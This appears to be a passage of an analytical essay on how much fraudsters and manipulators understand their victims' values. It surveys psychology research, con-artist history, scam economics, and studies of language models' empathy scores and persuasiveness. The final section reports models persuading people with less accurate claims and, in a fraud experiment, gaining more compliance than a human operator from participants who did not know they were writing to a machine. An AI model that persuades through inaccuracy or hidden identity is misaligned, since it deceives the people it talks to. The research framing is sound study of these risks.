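Even if the skill is real, it is a crude form of influence knowledge. A man who can tell from a woman's stride that she would be easy to rob has learned something about what he can get away with, but not where she is going or whom she supports with her wages. He could judge her just as well if they shared no language. Similarly, the fraudster might pick out the widow at a bus stop because she looks frail and alone, without learning anything about her church.

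*Psychopathic Individuals Can Use Your Personality Traits to Detect Vulnerability* (Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, 2022) describes evidence that men with psychopathic traits may also be able to use information about people's personalities to choose targets. A personality profile reveals more about someone than her walk does, but a manipulator can still use it without understanding her. If he has learned that anxious, agreeable people tend to give in, he doesn't need to know what she is anxious about.

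An experiment by Keita Masui and colleagues, described by the journalist Eric Dolan (2024) in *Men with dark triad traits accurately detect similar traits in others' faces*, also seems to support the folk belief. They photographed 59 young Japanese men and women and measured their dark traits. For each trait and sex, they digitally blended the faces of the five highest scorers into one portrait and those of the five lowest scorers into another. Then 170 people tried to pick the high scorers' portrait from each pair. Men with more dark traits were better at this when the trait was Machiavellianism and the faces were male.

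This result is narrow and seems to depend on a single pair of blended faces. Participants in general did worse than chance with male faces, so the men with dark traits could have beaten the others without being good at the task. Women higher in psychopathy or narcissism were worse than other women at detecting these traits in men. Masui suggests that people with dark traits may be able to judge potential targets by their appearance, but the experiment tested whether they could spot other manipulators, who are presumably the people they should most avoid.

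### Expecting others to be like oneself

A manipulator who has chosen a victim still has to predict what she will do, so he needs some idea of what motivates people. His own character may mislead him because of what psychologists call assumed similarity, the tendency to judge that strangers share one's own characteristics.

*Strangers in the dark* (Tan, Hilbig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people high in the dark factor, D, expect strangers to be high in D too. We would expect them to, because D by definition includes beliefs that justify exploiting other people, such as the belief that everybody would do the same.

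The researchers first tested this on 702 visitors to a website where people can measure their own D. The visitors said how far they agreed with 16 statements, such as one about enjoying tormenting people who annoy them. They then rated the same statements for a stranger picked at random from the population. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was .40. In four further studies, participants rated people they had seen only in photographs:

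| Whom participants rated | Number of participants | Correlation with their own D |
|---|---|---|
| A typical stranger | 702 | .40 |
| A person in a photograph | 325 | .34 |
| One man and one woman in photographs | 111 | .35 (same sex), .37 (other sex) |
| A person in a photograph, two years after rating themselves | 834 | .25 |
| The most or least attractive of the people shown | 238 | .27 (attractive), −.08 (unattractive), .09 overall |

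In the study with the two-year gap, a bad mood on the day can't explain the link between answers from 2019 and answers from 2021. Accurate beliefs about sex differences also seem unlikely to explain the correlation. Men score higher on D than women on average, so if participants had rated only their own sex, they might have seemed to assume similarity when they were just right about men or women in general. But the correlation was about the same when participants rated the other sex.

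In the first study, participants rated the typical stranger 2.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The standard deviation was 0.7 both for these ratings and for participants' ratings of themselves. With a correlation of .40, the predicted rating of the stranger rises by .40 × 0.7 = 0.28 for each standard deviation of the participant's own D. Someone one standard deviation above average in D is predicted to rate the stranger 2.88, and someone one standard deviation below average is predicted to rate the same stranger 2.32.

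They can't both be right about the typical stranger, but we can't tell from the correlation which of them is wrong. Participants rated themselves 2.0 on average. If that were the true population average, both people would be too cynical, and the one with higher D would be further off. But people tend to play down their faults, and visitors to a website about dark personality are not a random sample. If the true average were 2.9, the person with higher D would be almost exactly right, and the one with lower D would be too trusting and so easier to cheat.

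Everyone does this, including people very low in D. It can be sensible for someone who knows nothing about a stranger, because his own reactions are weak evidence of how people react. They are a worse guide the more unusual he is, and he makes a mistake if he keeps relying on them when he has better evidence, such as what the stranger has told him.

People who behave well also project their worse impulses. In *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, Simão and Mata (2023) gave students choices like taking one of three apples, two green and one red, before an unknown person took one. Taking the red apple leaves the next person with no choice of colour. In the second study, 121 students took the unique item an average of 7.7 times out of 12, but their estimates implied that other people would take it 8.6 times. Students who felt more tempted to take it themselves tended to think others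 were more selfish. Those who found it hard to leave the red apple were likely to think others would take it, even if they left it themselves.

In the two-year study, assumed similarity was much stronger for people participants found likeable, and in the last study it appeared only for attractive people. Tan and colleagues did not expect attractiveness to matter if people assume similarity only to excuse their own behaviour, so they suggest that people also like to think they have something in common with those who appeal to them.

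Tan and colleagues also cite evidence that people assume the most similarity on traits closely tied to values, such as honesty. Projecting these traits does the most to distort a manipulator's understanding of other people's reasons. People high in D tend to want status and power. People high in Machiavellianism give somewhat less weight to caring for others, with correlations between −.17 and −.32 in four samples in *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* (Niemi and Young, 2013). If the fraudster thinks the widow is like him, he may decide that she is leaving money to the church to get her name on a plaque.

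He might then write to her promising a plaque. She might send a cheque because she is grateful to the congregation, and be too polite to say she doesn't want the plaque. He would become more confident in his theory, even though it is completely wrong.

### Beliefs that make themselves come true

The psychologists Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski described a related trap in their 1970 paper, *Social Interaction Basis of Cooperators' and Competitors' Beliefs about Others*. They studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or compete. Both do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by competing while the other cooperates. Competitive players expected nearly everyone to compete, while cooperative players expected a mix of both.

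Kelley and Stahelski argued that competitive players get this view from experience they create themselves. Suppose a competitive man plays several rounds with a cooperative woman. She cooperates at first, loses money and starts competing to protect herself. He sees her compete and concludes that she was like him all along. A cooperative player in his place would have seen her go on cooperating. Over a lifetime, he may meet hundreds of cooperative people and rarely see one cooperate for long.

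A competitive player's predictions could be quite accurate in games he plays himself. He would correctly expect people to compete with him but misunderstand why they do, and he would struggle to explain how they treat each other. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that cooperative people also assume others are like them, so the two kinds of player may differ less than Kelley and Stahelski thought.

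Dark traits don't always make people too cynical, however. Puthillam's *Helpful or not* describes two studies of how well people recognize help. In one, 679 people read short descriptions of someone giving a lot of help or very little, and those higher in psychopathy or Machiavellianism judged the helpfulness less accurately. In the other, with 1,059 participants, people higher in psychopathy tended to see others as more helpful than those people really were.

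That mistake is the opposite of the one the theory of D predicts. Perhaps people high in psychopathy pay too little attention to distinguish a lot of help from a little, in which case they would overrate unhelpful people and underrate helpful ones. Whatever the cause, someone who can't tell who has gone out of their way for him will have trouble knowing who is fond of him, which a manipulator would want to know.

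Machiavellians did better in Puthillam's second study, which included an ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. People higher in Machiavellianism were less likely to reject a helpful offer, and Puthillam takes this to mean that they recognized the help. But a person who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, whether or not he sees it as kind.

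### How can a cynic make money from people?

Machiavellians often come out ahead in economic games, even though people with dark traits may be ordinary or poor judges of others. In some games, this is because they keep more for themselves.

*Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game* (Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei, 2018) tested 116 Hungarian students in a trust game. The first player received 1,000 forints (about $4) and decided how much to send to the second. The amount sent was doubled, and the second player decided how much to send back. Every student played each role once.

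As first players, students high in Machiavellianism sent 532 forints on average and those low in it sent 547, so the high scorers trusted a stranger with money despite their low opinion of people. As second players, the high scorers returned 427 forints, compared with 514 for the low scorers, and finished about 6% richer. None of this required them to read anyone, since the students played anonymously and would never meet their partner, who was in fact the experimenter.

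Machiavellians change their behaviour when they can be punished for it. *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* (Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2007) compared how people share money when a partner can and can't punish them for being unfair. According to Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment*, the most Machiavellian participants gave little or nothing when they were safe from punishment, and just enough to avoid it when they weren't.

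The rules of the experiment made clear when punishment was possible, so the Machiavellians didn't need the "fine sense of when punishment is in the air" that Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers, thinks such people have. They had to work out how much they needed to give to escape punishment. That required knowing roughly what other people regard as unfair, which is verdict knowledge, but not why people would give up their own money to punish a stranger.

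Over several rounds, players can also learn from what the others do. Andrea Czibor and Bereczkei attribute Machiavellians' success to this in their 2012 paper, *Machiavellian people's success results from monitoring their partners*.

A public goods game shows how someone can exploit others while misreading all of them. Suppose four players each get 10 coins in every round and choose how many to put into a pot. The pot doubles, and the players share it equally. A player gets back only half a coin for each coin they put in, so each does best by giving nothing, but all four do better if everyone gives than if no one does.

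A cynic with 10 coins joins three people who each put 8 coins into a pot that is doubled and split equally. If he also gives 8, the pot doubles from 32 to 64, his share is 16, and with the 2 coins he kept he has 18. If he gives nothing, he has 22. But suppose the others then feel cheated and stop giving, so that he makes only 10 in every later round. When he plays with a similar group, he tries giving 5 and finds that they put up with it. He now makes 19.5 coins a round, which is more than he would make by giving 8 and, from the second round on, more in total than he would make by giving nothing.

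He found the right amount by trial and error. He may have expected the others to keep everything, but he could see them put in 8 coins and predict that they would do it again. He can still have a low opinion of them, because he can tell himself that they are naive or showing off. Being wrong about their motives doesn't hurt him as long as he corrects his predictions about what they do.

Not knowing why the other players give becomes a problem for the cynic when the game changes. Perhaps one of the three gives because she thinks it is fair, another because the group can see what he gives, and the third because she has noticed that the first needs the money. If the experimenter makes contributions secret, the second player will probably stop giving and the others may carry on. If the first player leaves, the third may stop. The cynic has seen all three put in the same 8 coins a round, so he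 can't tell which of them will stop.

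## How much does a con artist need to know about a victim's values?

Unlike the cynic in the public goods game, who gets into trouble when the experimenter changes the rules, a con artist sets up the situation himself. He decides what the victim sees and whom she meets, and he can disappear as soon as he has the money. If he plans well, nothing will reveal how little he knows about why she trusts him or what her savings are for.

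He still has to know something about her. How much depends on the kind of fraud, and some kinds require surprisingly little.

### The big con

David Maurer's *The Big Con* (1940) is the classic account of professional swindlers in the United States. Maurer, a linguist who studied criminals' slang, got his material by talking to con men. The big con was a fraud that took thousands of dollars from one wealthy victim, known as the mark.

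Maurer lists ten steps in every big con. The swindlers found a rich man, won his confidence and showed him a dishonest way to make money, such as betting on a race whose result they claimed to know. They let him win at first. Then they worked out how much he would invest, sent him home to get it, and took it from him in a fake betting shop or broker's office, where all the other customers were in on the fraud. Finally, they got him out of the way and made sure the police did nothing.

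They also divided the work. The roper found the mark and brought him in. The insideman then took charge of him, and a crowd of others played clerks and gamblers.

The fight store, an earlier and cruder fraud, shows how little the roper had to know. He posed as the secretary of a millionaire who travelled the country with his own boxer and bet heavily on him. He told the mark that his employer treated him badly, that the boxer had agreed to lose the next fight, and that he needed someone to bet on the opponent and share the winnings. During the fight, the opponent collapsed with blood spurting from his mouth, and a "doctor" declared him dead. Prize fighting was illegal in most states, so everyone rushed to leave town, including the mark, who had lost his bet and now feared arrest.

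The roper could tell this story to anyone. He only had to know that the mark would like easy money at a rich man's expense and would fear the police, which is true of many people. It didn't matter whether the mark wanted the money for a racehorse or for his daughter's medical bills.

The big con relied on verdict knowledge. A mark who complained had to admit that he had tried to cheat someone, and the swindlers knew how a court and his neighbours would judge that. Con men and police officials both told Maurer that about 90% of victims never went to the police.

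When the swindlers lacked insight into a particular man, they could let him win and watch how he reacted, rather than having to predict it. They also sorted people by type, according to *Homo Sapiens*, a Law & Liberty essay that draws on Maurer. They avoided lawyers, assumed that professors were too poor to bother with, and liked dentists and bankers. They especially prized men who boasted about secret affairs or about deals that skirted the rules, and who thereby told the roper most of what he needed to know.

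Maurer thought the insideman needed much more than this. In a later version of the book, quoted on the website biblio-excerptise, he credits insidemen with a "superb knowledge of psychology", because they had to keep the mark under control for days or weeks. This is plausible, since a mark who starts to have doubts won't follow a script. But the others could mostly learn their lines and take their cues from the insideman, so a group can exploit someone even if hardly anyone in it understands him.

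Maurer accepted the con men's own theory of why their methods worked, which was that "you can't cheat an honest man." Swindlers have obvious reasons to like this theory, and their experience would have seemed to confirm it, because honest people dropped out when they heard about the fixed race and only those willing to cheat stayed long enough to lose their savings. Kelley and Stahelski's competitive players made a similar mistake when they took behaviour they had provoked as a sign of what people are like.

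The historian Amy Reading describes the beginning of the con differently in The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men*. The swindler first invited the mark to help with some gesture of friendship or philanthropy, and only gradually hinted that the scheme might not be legal. The further in the mark was, the fewer chances he had to ask questions. If Reading is right, some marks got involved because they wanted to help. A roper could take money from a hundred of them while mistakenly believing that greed had drawn them in from the start, and his methods would work just as well.

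All of this is hard to check. Maurer's informants were criminals describing their own skill. He changed some names and details to protect them and their victims, and he asked in his will for his papers to be destroyed.

### Keeping the victim quiet

A mark who has lost his savings may go to the police despite the embarrassment. In *On Cooling the Mark Out*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1952) describes how one of the swindlers sometimes stayed behind to console the victim until the victim was ready to accept the loss and go home. Con men called this cooling the mark out.

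To do it well, the cooler had to know why the mark was so angry. Goffman thinks the mark was angry about more than losing a lot of money. By joining the scheme, he had committed himself to the idea that he was too shrewd to be fooled, and he had just proved himself wrong. The cooler therefore had to offer him another way of seeing himself. Maurer describes marks similarly in a passage quoted on Goodreads. He says most had made, married or inherited money, had come to credit their own superior judgment for it, and had friends who encouraged them to think so.

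Cooling required more understanding than anything the roper did in the fight store. If a cooler thinks the mark is upset only about the money, he might offer to return a tenth of it, and the mark might take this as a further insult. A cooler who knows that the man's pride is hurt would expect that reaction and try something else. If the cooler is wrong about why the mark is upset, the gang may go to prison.

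Still, the cooler had the unusual advantage of knowing how the mark saw himself, because he and his colleagues had spent days encouraging the mark to think he was too clever to lose. Many of the methods Goffman describes also work on all sorts of people. The cooler could let the mark shout until he calmed down, or keep him hoping he might get his money back until he got used to the loss. Staff who handle complaints in shops and restaurants use some of the same methods on customers they have never met.

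The swindlers could also silence a mark without understanding him. The fake death in the fight store scared him out of town, and bribes to the police made his complaints useless even if the gang had misjudged him.

Goffman's essay is mainly about how people in general adapt to failure, from rejected lovers to employees who miss a promotion, and isn't a study of con men at work. But he suggests that a con man protects himself from remorse by telling himself that the mark is a fool and "not a full-fledged person". He also thinks that people find cooling distasteful because they can't help feeling some guilt when they see someone suffer up close. If he is right, some swindlers were not indifferent to their victims and needed an excuse for what they did. The excuse could make the victims harder to understand, because a cooler who has convinced himself that the mark is a fool may struggle to guess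 what would console him.

### Feeling understood

A victim who says the swindler really understood her may be right, but people very easily come to feel understood. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave a personality test to the 39 students in his class, and a week later he handed each of them a typed description with the student's name on it. Every description contained the same 13 statements, mostly taken from an astrology book. They said, for example, that the reader tended to be self-critical and had a lot of unused ability.

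The students rated how well the description revealed their basic characteristics, from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.26, and 16 students gave it a 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

So someone who knew nothing about any individual student was right 78% of the time by the students' own account. If a fraudster tells a stranger 13 things about herself and she agrees with ten, he has been no more accurate than an astrology book. Forer argues that a method is convincing only if it produces a variety of correct predictions that distinguish one person from another. Researchers who study first impressions measure distinctive accuracy for the same reason.

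Noticing mistakes did not make the students much more suspicious. The most critical student accepted only five of the statements and gave the description a 2, but still rated the test itself 4 out of 5.

Cold reading is the art of convincing a stranger that you know all about her. In *Cold Reading* (1977), the psychologist Ray Hyman explains that the least skilled fortune tellers memorize a few general descriptions and choose one to suit the customer's age and sex. This works because, as Hyman puts it, "The client will do the rest." She searches her memory for something that fits a vague remark, and later she remembers the reader as having mentioned the specific thing. Hyman once watched a client talk for 75% of a tea-leaf reading. Afterwards, she insisted that she hadn't said a word, and praised the reader for telling her what she had said herself.

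Palm readers can fool themselves too. Hyman started reading palms as a teenager to earn money, and after a few years he believed in it. Then a fellow performer suggested telling clients the opposite of what their palms indicated. To his horror, these readings were just as successful. A manipulator who is proud of his insight may likewise have no better evidence for it than that people keep agreeing with him.

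In an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, which Hyman describes, people explained a personal problem and then asked a "counselor" in the next room yes-or-no questions. The answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant was sure that the counselor fully understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

Knowing a person well may not even help much in seeming to understand them. Norman Sundberg gave 44 students a well-established personality test and had two experienced psychologists write a description of each student from the results. Each student then had to choose between their own description and a fake one meant to suit anybody, and 26 thought the fake described them better. The real descriptions clearly had no large advantage, though a sample of 44 is too small to show that people prefer fakes.

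Skilled cold readers do learn something about the individual. Hyman retells a story about a woman of around 30 who visited a cold reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding ring, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her no money, and that she now worked on her feet. He concluded that another man had proposed to her, and that she wanted to accept but felt guilty about marrying again so soon. He told her it was all right to accept.

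This reader apparently understood the woman's reasons for hesitating as well as what she wanted, but he got there mostly by knowing what people in her position tend to worry about. Hyman says that good readers begin with general remarks, watch how the client reacts and drop any guess that falls flat, so early mistakes do little harm. The story also comes from a magician, who would have had less reason to tell it if the reader had guessed wrong. The reader only had to give the woman permission to do what she already wanted. If she had asked what she owed her late husband's mother, he would have had to start guessing again.

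The fraudster could learn about the widow's church in much the same way, by saying that it must mean a great deal to her and letting her talk.

### Letting victims select themselves

A fraudster who writes to a million strangers can't get to know them all. *A Qualitative Analysis of Advance Fee Fraud E-mail Schemes* (Holt and Graves, 2007) describes a fraud in which the sender claims to need help moving a large sum of money out of the country. People who agree to help have to pay one fee after another, and the large sum never arrives.

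Many of these letters are famously hard to believe. On one website that collects them, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, even though many people already associated Nigeria with this kind of fraud. Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, explains why this might make sense in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012).

Sending an e-mail costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. A fraudster therefore loses money on everyone who writes back and then realizes that it is a fraud. Suppose that a share d of the people who receive the letter can be defrauded. Of these, a fraction t reply, and of everyone else, a fraction f reply. Each successful fraud brings in G, and each reply costs C to pursue. In a slightly simplified version of Herley's model, the fraudster makes a profit only if

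d·t·(G − C) > (1 − d)·f·C

The left side is what he earns, per letter sent, from people who end up paying. The right side is what he wastes on people who reply but never pay. Dividing both sides by d·f·(G − C) shows how much more often the first group has to reply than the second:

t/f > [(1 − d)/d] × [C/(G − C)]

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 can be defrauded, a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and each reply costs $20. The first bracket is then 9,999 and the second is 20/1,980, or 1/99, so t/f must be greater than 101. This means people who can't be defrauded must reply less than about a hundredth as often as people who can.

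Now imagine that he can send either a plausible letter or an absurd one to a million people, 100 of whom can be defrauded:

| | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 50 | 20 |
| Replies from people who won't pay | 9,999 (1%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| Profit from those who pay | $99,000 | $39,600 |
| Cost of those who don't | $199,980 | $10,000 |
| Overall result | $100,980 loss | $29,600 profit |

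The plausible letter brings in more than twice as many victims but still loses a lot of money. The absurd letter puts off nearly everyone who would have wasted the fraudster's time. He doesn't have to judge who is gullible, because gullible people identify themselves by replying. This selection can take the place of understanding his victims. He may not even know why the letter works, since he could copy whatever has made money before. Herley thinks attackers are more likely to find the best strategy by trial and error than by analysis.

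Choosing victims by studying them would be much harder. The letter-writer needs to pick out victims 100 times as often as nonvictims. In the earlier example of two men watching people walk, the less cautious one picked out victims only about twice as often.

Herley also considers an attacker who is quite good at judging who is suitable. Shown one suitable and one unsuitable person, this attacker can tell which is which 90% of the time, and a success earns him nine times what a failure costs. If one person in ten is suitable, he profits most by going after about 82% of the suitable people. If only one in 100 is suitable, that falls to 34%, so a tenfold drop in suitable people leaves him with 24 times fewer victims. He would need to study many past victims to improve his judgment, but he can't find that many until it improves.

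The main weakness of Herley's explanation is that it rests on economic reasoning and not on anything fraudsters have said or done. flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* cites research in which the victims were mainly well-educated people such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. The inequality can allow for this, because it depends on who replies and pays, however educated they are. But the finding fits badly with Herley's idea that the letters select people too naive to search for "Nigeria" online.

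Jakobsson's *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* reports that these frauds were becoming more targeted, which made them believable to more people and increased what they earned. In the model, this would pay when replies are cheap to pursue, because the fraudster no longer needs to frighten off sensible people. If each reply cost $1 to pursue instead of $20, people who can be defrauded would need to reply only five times as often as others. The plausible letter would then make about $90,000 and the absurd one about $39,000.

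In a 2024 experiment, *Fraudsters target the elderly*, researchers used an automated system to correspond with 296 e-mail fraudsters, who engaged significantly more with a profile of an elderly woman. This suggests that fraudsters choose where to spend their effort, as Herley assumes. It also shows how crude the choice can be, since they couldn't tell from her age and sex what she valued.

### Shared values as bait

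Affinity fraud exploits its victims' values. The swindler targets a group, such as a church or an ethnic community, and either belongs to it or pretends to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warns that these swindlers often enlist respected leaders of the group, who may not realize the scheme is fraudulent. It also warns that members who discover the fraud often try to sort it out within the group instead of telling the authorities.

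In 2012 the SEC sued Ephren Taylor, who had toured American churches giving talks on building wealth. Taylor called himself "the Social Capitalist", mentioned that he was a minister's son, and offered investments that were supposed to do good as well as earn a return. According to the SEC, he was running a Ponzi scheme that took in more than $11 million. Some of the money went to promoting his books and his wife's singing career. He later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

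Taylor's pitch depended on knowing that many churchgoers want their savings to do some good. He knew one of their reasons for investing, and a swindler who thought churchgoers cared only about returns would have planned a different talk. But he needed to know only what members of such congregations tend to have in common, which he, as a minister's son, could have picked up as a child. He didn't need to know why one member wanted to help small businesses and another wanted to support missionaries, or how much either would give up to do so.

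Trust made up for much of what he didn't know. A member whose pastor welcomes a speaker may rely on the pastor's judgment instead of looking closely at the investment. Meredith Knight's review of Maria Konnikova's book *The Confidence Game* makes a similar point about cons in general, that they work mostly because people are naturally inclined to trust. The group's loyalty can also keep victims quiet afterwards. Members of a congregation may persuade each other not to call the police, so the con artist may not need someone like Goffman's cooler, who had to stay behind and talk to the mark.

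Suppose the fraudster joins the widow's church and invites members to invest in a fund that puts up new church buildings. He knows the hymns, and he knows that people there admire generosity. If she loves her own church because of the people who sat with her husband, the fund may not interest her, and he will have completely misunderstood what she values. But he doesn't need every member to invest. He can move on to someone who cares about buildings, so his victims select themselves by responding, much as they do with the absurd letter.

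### Months of conversation

In romance fraud, criminals pretend online to be in love with someone, then ask for money. The deception can last for months, and the victim may confide in the supposed partner every day. This kind of fraud should therefore be the most likely to teach criminals what their victims value and why.

The psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed 20 victims of online romance scams and in 2013 described the stages they went through. They were looking for an ideal partner and came across a profile that seemed to describe one. After a period of intense, intimate messages, the scammer began asking for money, often because of some supposed crisis. Whitty and Tom Buchanan later reported that losing the relationship upset most victims more than losing the money, and that many described the loss of the relationship as a death.

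A romance fraudster has to know that the relationship matters to the victim, but he doesn't have to know how losing it will feel to her, because he will usually have stopped writing to her by then.

While the fraud lasts, he may learn a good deal about her reasons. If he invents a crisis involving something she has told him she cares about, he has to predict how she will judge a situation she has never faced, which is close to the test of understanding proposed earlier. But his task is easier than that test. He only needs to predict whether she will send money. If he gets something wrong, she may explain it away because she wants the relationship to be real, and he can try again next week. He could become very good at predicting her payments and still have no idea what she would do about her will if her parish merged.

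Victims' accounts can't show how much the criminals understood. Forer's students felt well described by a list of statements that fitted almost anyone, and people hoping for an ideal partner have a much stronger motive to feel understood. A fraudster can seem attentive by asking about a hospital appointment that a victim mentioned the day before, but he only needs to reread their messages to do this.

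Evidence from con artists themselves is also weak. Successful con men exaggerate, and prisoners are a poor sample because, according to Maurer, few good con men ever came to trial. Konnikova's book relies on autobiographies, news reports and interviews. None of this work measured what con men knew about their victims' values.

More recent research has studied organized operations, many in Southeast Asia, that use a fake romance to draw victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. Gilad Gressel and colleagues reported in 2025 on interviews with 145 insiders. They concluded that 87% of the labour was conversational tasks systematic enough for software to take over. Someone who follows such a system needs little understanding of the victim, just as the men who played clerks in the fake betting shop did not have to understand the mark.

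Many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims whom gangs hold in guarded compounds and force to defraud strangers. One of them might understand the lonely woman he is writing to very well, and even pity her, but still send the next message because of what his captors will do to him if he doesn't. She couldn't tell from his messages whether he was callous or terrified.

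## Do AI systems show understanding of people without concern for them?

The victim of a romance fraud has only messages to judge by. Researchers who study a language model also see mostly what it writes, but unlike anyone dealing with a con artist, they can put the model back in the same situation many times, change one fact, and check whether its behaviour changes.

A simpler approach is to give models the tests psychologists use on people. The results look a lot like the popular picture of a psychopath.

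### Empathy tests

*Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested 11 language models between June and November 2024. Three of its four tests measure cognitive empathy. In the first, the model reads short stories about misunderstandings, double bluffs, white lies and persuasion, and explains what the characters are thinking. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all got full marks.

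The second test asks which emotion a situation would cause. GPT-4o got 80% right, compared with 71% for 118 psychology students in Sydney, and the other two models did about as well as the students. On the third test, which uses photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and Claude 40%, compared with 67% for Italian master's students. Gemini recognized happiness only 6% of the time.

The full marks on the stories are less impressive than they sound, because the comparison group was children aged 5 to 12. The second test is better evidence, but it is old enough that its questions may have been in the models' training data. Developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones.

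The fourth test, the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, is meant to measure affective empathy. People rate how often each of 16 statements about their feelings is true of them, for a total score between 0 and 64. Psychology undergraduates averaged about 44.5. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 12.5 and Gemini 12, and five other models scored 0.

Those zeros are suspicious. Half of the statements describe concern for others, and the other half describe indifference and are meant to be scored in reverse. A respondent with no feelings of either kind would answer "never" to everything and score 8 × 0 + 8 × 4 = 32. To score 0, a model would have to claim that it never feels concern and is always indifferent. Williams and Rosman describe the total as the sum of the answers. If they didn't reverse any, a model that answered "never" throughout would score 0, and one that refused to answer might too. Either explanation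 seems more likely than five models all choosing the most callous answer to every statement.

Even with perfect scoring, it isn't clear what the questionnaire would measure in a language model. A person who fills it in can remember how she felt when a friend was upset. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, argue that a model has no comparable experience to recall. They say that psychopathy blunts a person's emotional machinery, whereas a model has no such machinery at all. In their account, it works out each reply afresh from the text it is given, and it detects distress by associating certain ways of writing with certain emotions.

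Fabes and colleagues base this argument on how models are built, and they did no experiments. Knowing how a system computes its answers may not settle whether anything inside it works like a feeling. But the questionnaire can't settle that either, because training and instructions shape how a model describes itself. Fabes and colleagues point out that a few lines of instructions can make the same model sound warm or cold without changing its ability to detect distress. A developer could train a model to profess deep sympathy and score 60, but that score would be no better as evidence than GPT-4o's 14.

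### Predicting what people value

Williams and Rosman's tests don't cover what people value, but other researchers have tested whether models can predict it.

Models are good at predicting average moral judgments of familiar cases. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of .95. The scenarios came from published studies, so the model may have seen them in training, and the correlation may overstate how well it can predict people's verdicts. In 2025 Sarah Schröder and colleagues reworded such scenarios slightly, in ways that greatly changed their meaning. People's ratings changed a lot, much more than the models' did. A model might do this if it had learned which descriptions usually attract blame without learning what people object to in them.

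Predicting an individual's values is harder. Liwei Jiang and colleagues tested models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morality. They gave models some of a person's answers and had them predict that person's judgments on other questions. The best models were right only 55% to 65% of the time. A person's age, sex, country and other demographic details were a poor substitute for their other answers.

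More information about a person seems to help a model predict her answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it answer a standard social survey as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. So if someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions both times, the model would correctly predict her answers to about 68% of the questions.

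Tianyi Peng and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2025. They built "digital twins" of survey participants from detailed information about each one, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about .2. The detailed information helped the twins capture differences between people but did little to improve predictions of a given person's exact answers. This may be because many of the new studies put people in situations their earlier answers did not cover, whereas a two-hour interview about someone's life touches on much of what a social survey asks.

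These experiments come closer to measuring knowledge of reasons than any research on human manipulators, but they don't quite measure it, because a model can get many answers right just by knowing what similar people usually say. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### What did successful persuasion require?

If models need to know a person's values to influence them, telling a model about the person should make it more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this in three experiments published in *Science* in December 2025. The 76,977 participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds.

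Giving the model information about the person it was trying to persuade raised its persuasiveness by less than one percentage point on average. Other changes mattered much more. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be persuasive.

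The researchers also tried two strategies that depend more directly on the listener's values. In moral reframing, the persuader presents a position in terms of what the listener already believes is right. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the listener's views and experiences. Both worked less well than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

So the models changed people's minds mostly by presenting a lot of information, which they could have given to anyone. The information didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A listener who can't check 20 claims in a short conversation may be impressed by the number of them.

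Knowing someone's values may still help to persuade them. The models may have been bad at moral reframing, and a person who is good at it might have done better. Facts are also more relevant to an opinion about tax policy than to a decision to trust a stranger with one's savings.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. In their 2025 experiment, 900 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, sex, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement with its side were 81% higher than a human opponent's. Without them, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. The facts did not make human opponents more persuasive.

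The 95% confidence interval for the 81% figure runs from 26% to 161%, so the true advantage could be modest. The result was significant with the facts and not significant without them, but that doesn't prove the facts made the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues had about 85 times as many participants, so their estimate of the effect of personal information is more reliable. The facts were also mostly the kind collected in a census. Even if they did help, GPT-4 could have used them to guess which arguments appeal to young Democrats, for example, without learning what the particular person cared about.

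Research on fraud offers a closer comparison with con artists. Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders from romance fraud operations and ran an experiment in which 22 people exchanged messages with a human operator and a language model over a week. The participants did not know that one of their correspondents was a machine. At the end, 46% complied with a harmless request from the model and 18% with the same kind of request from the human. Participants also trusted the model more.

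With 22 people, those percentages amount to ten and four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model did better because it understood what participants valued. A model can answer at once and remember everything in the conversation, and it never gets bored. Any of these might have won people's trust.

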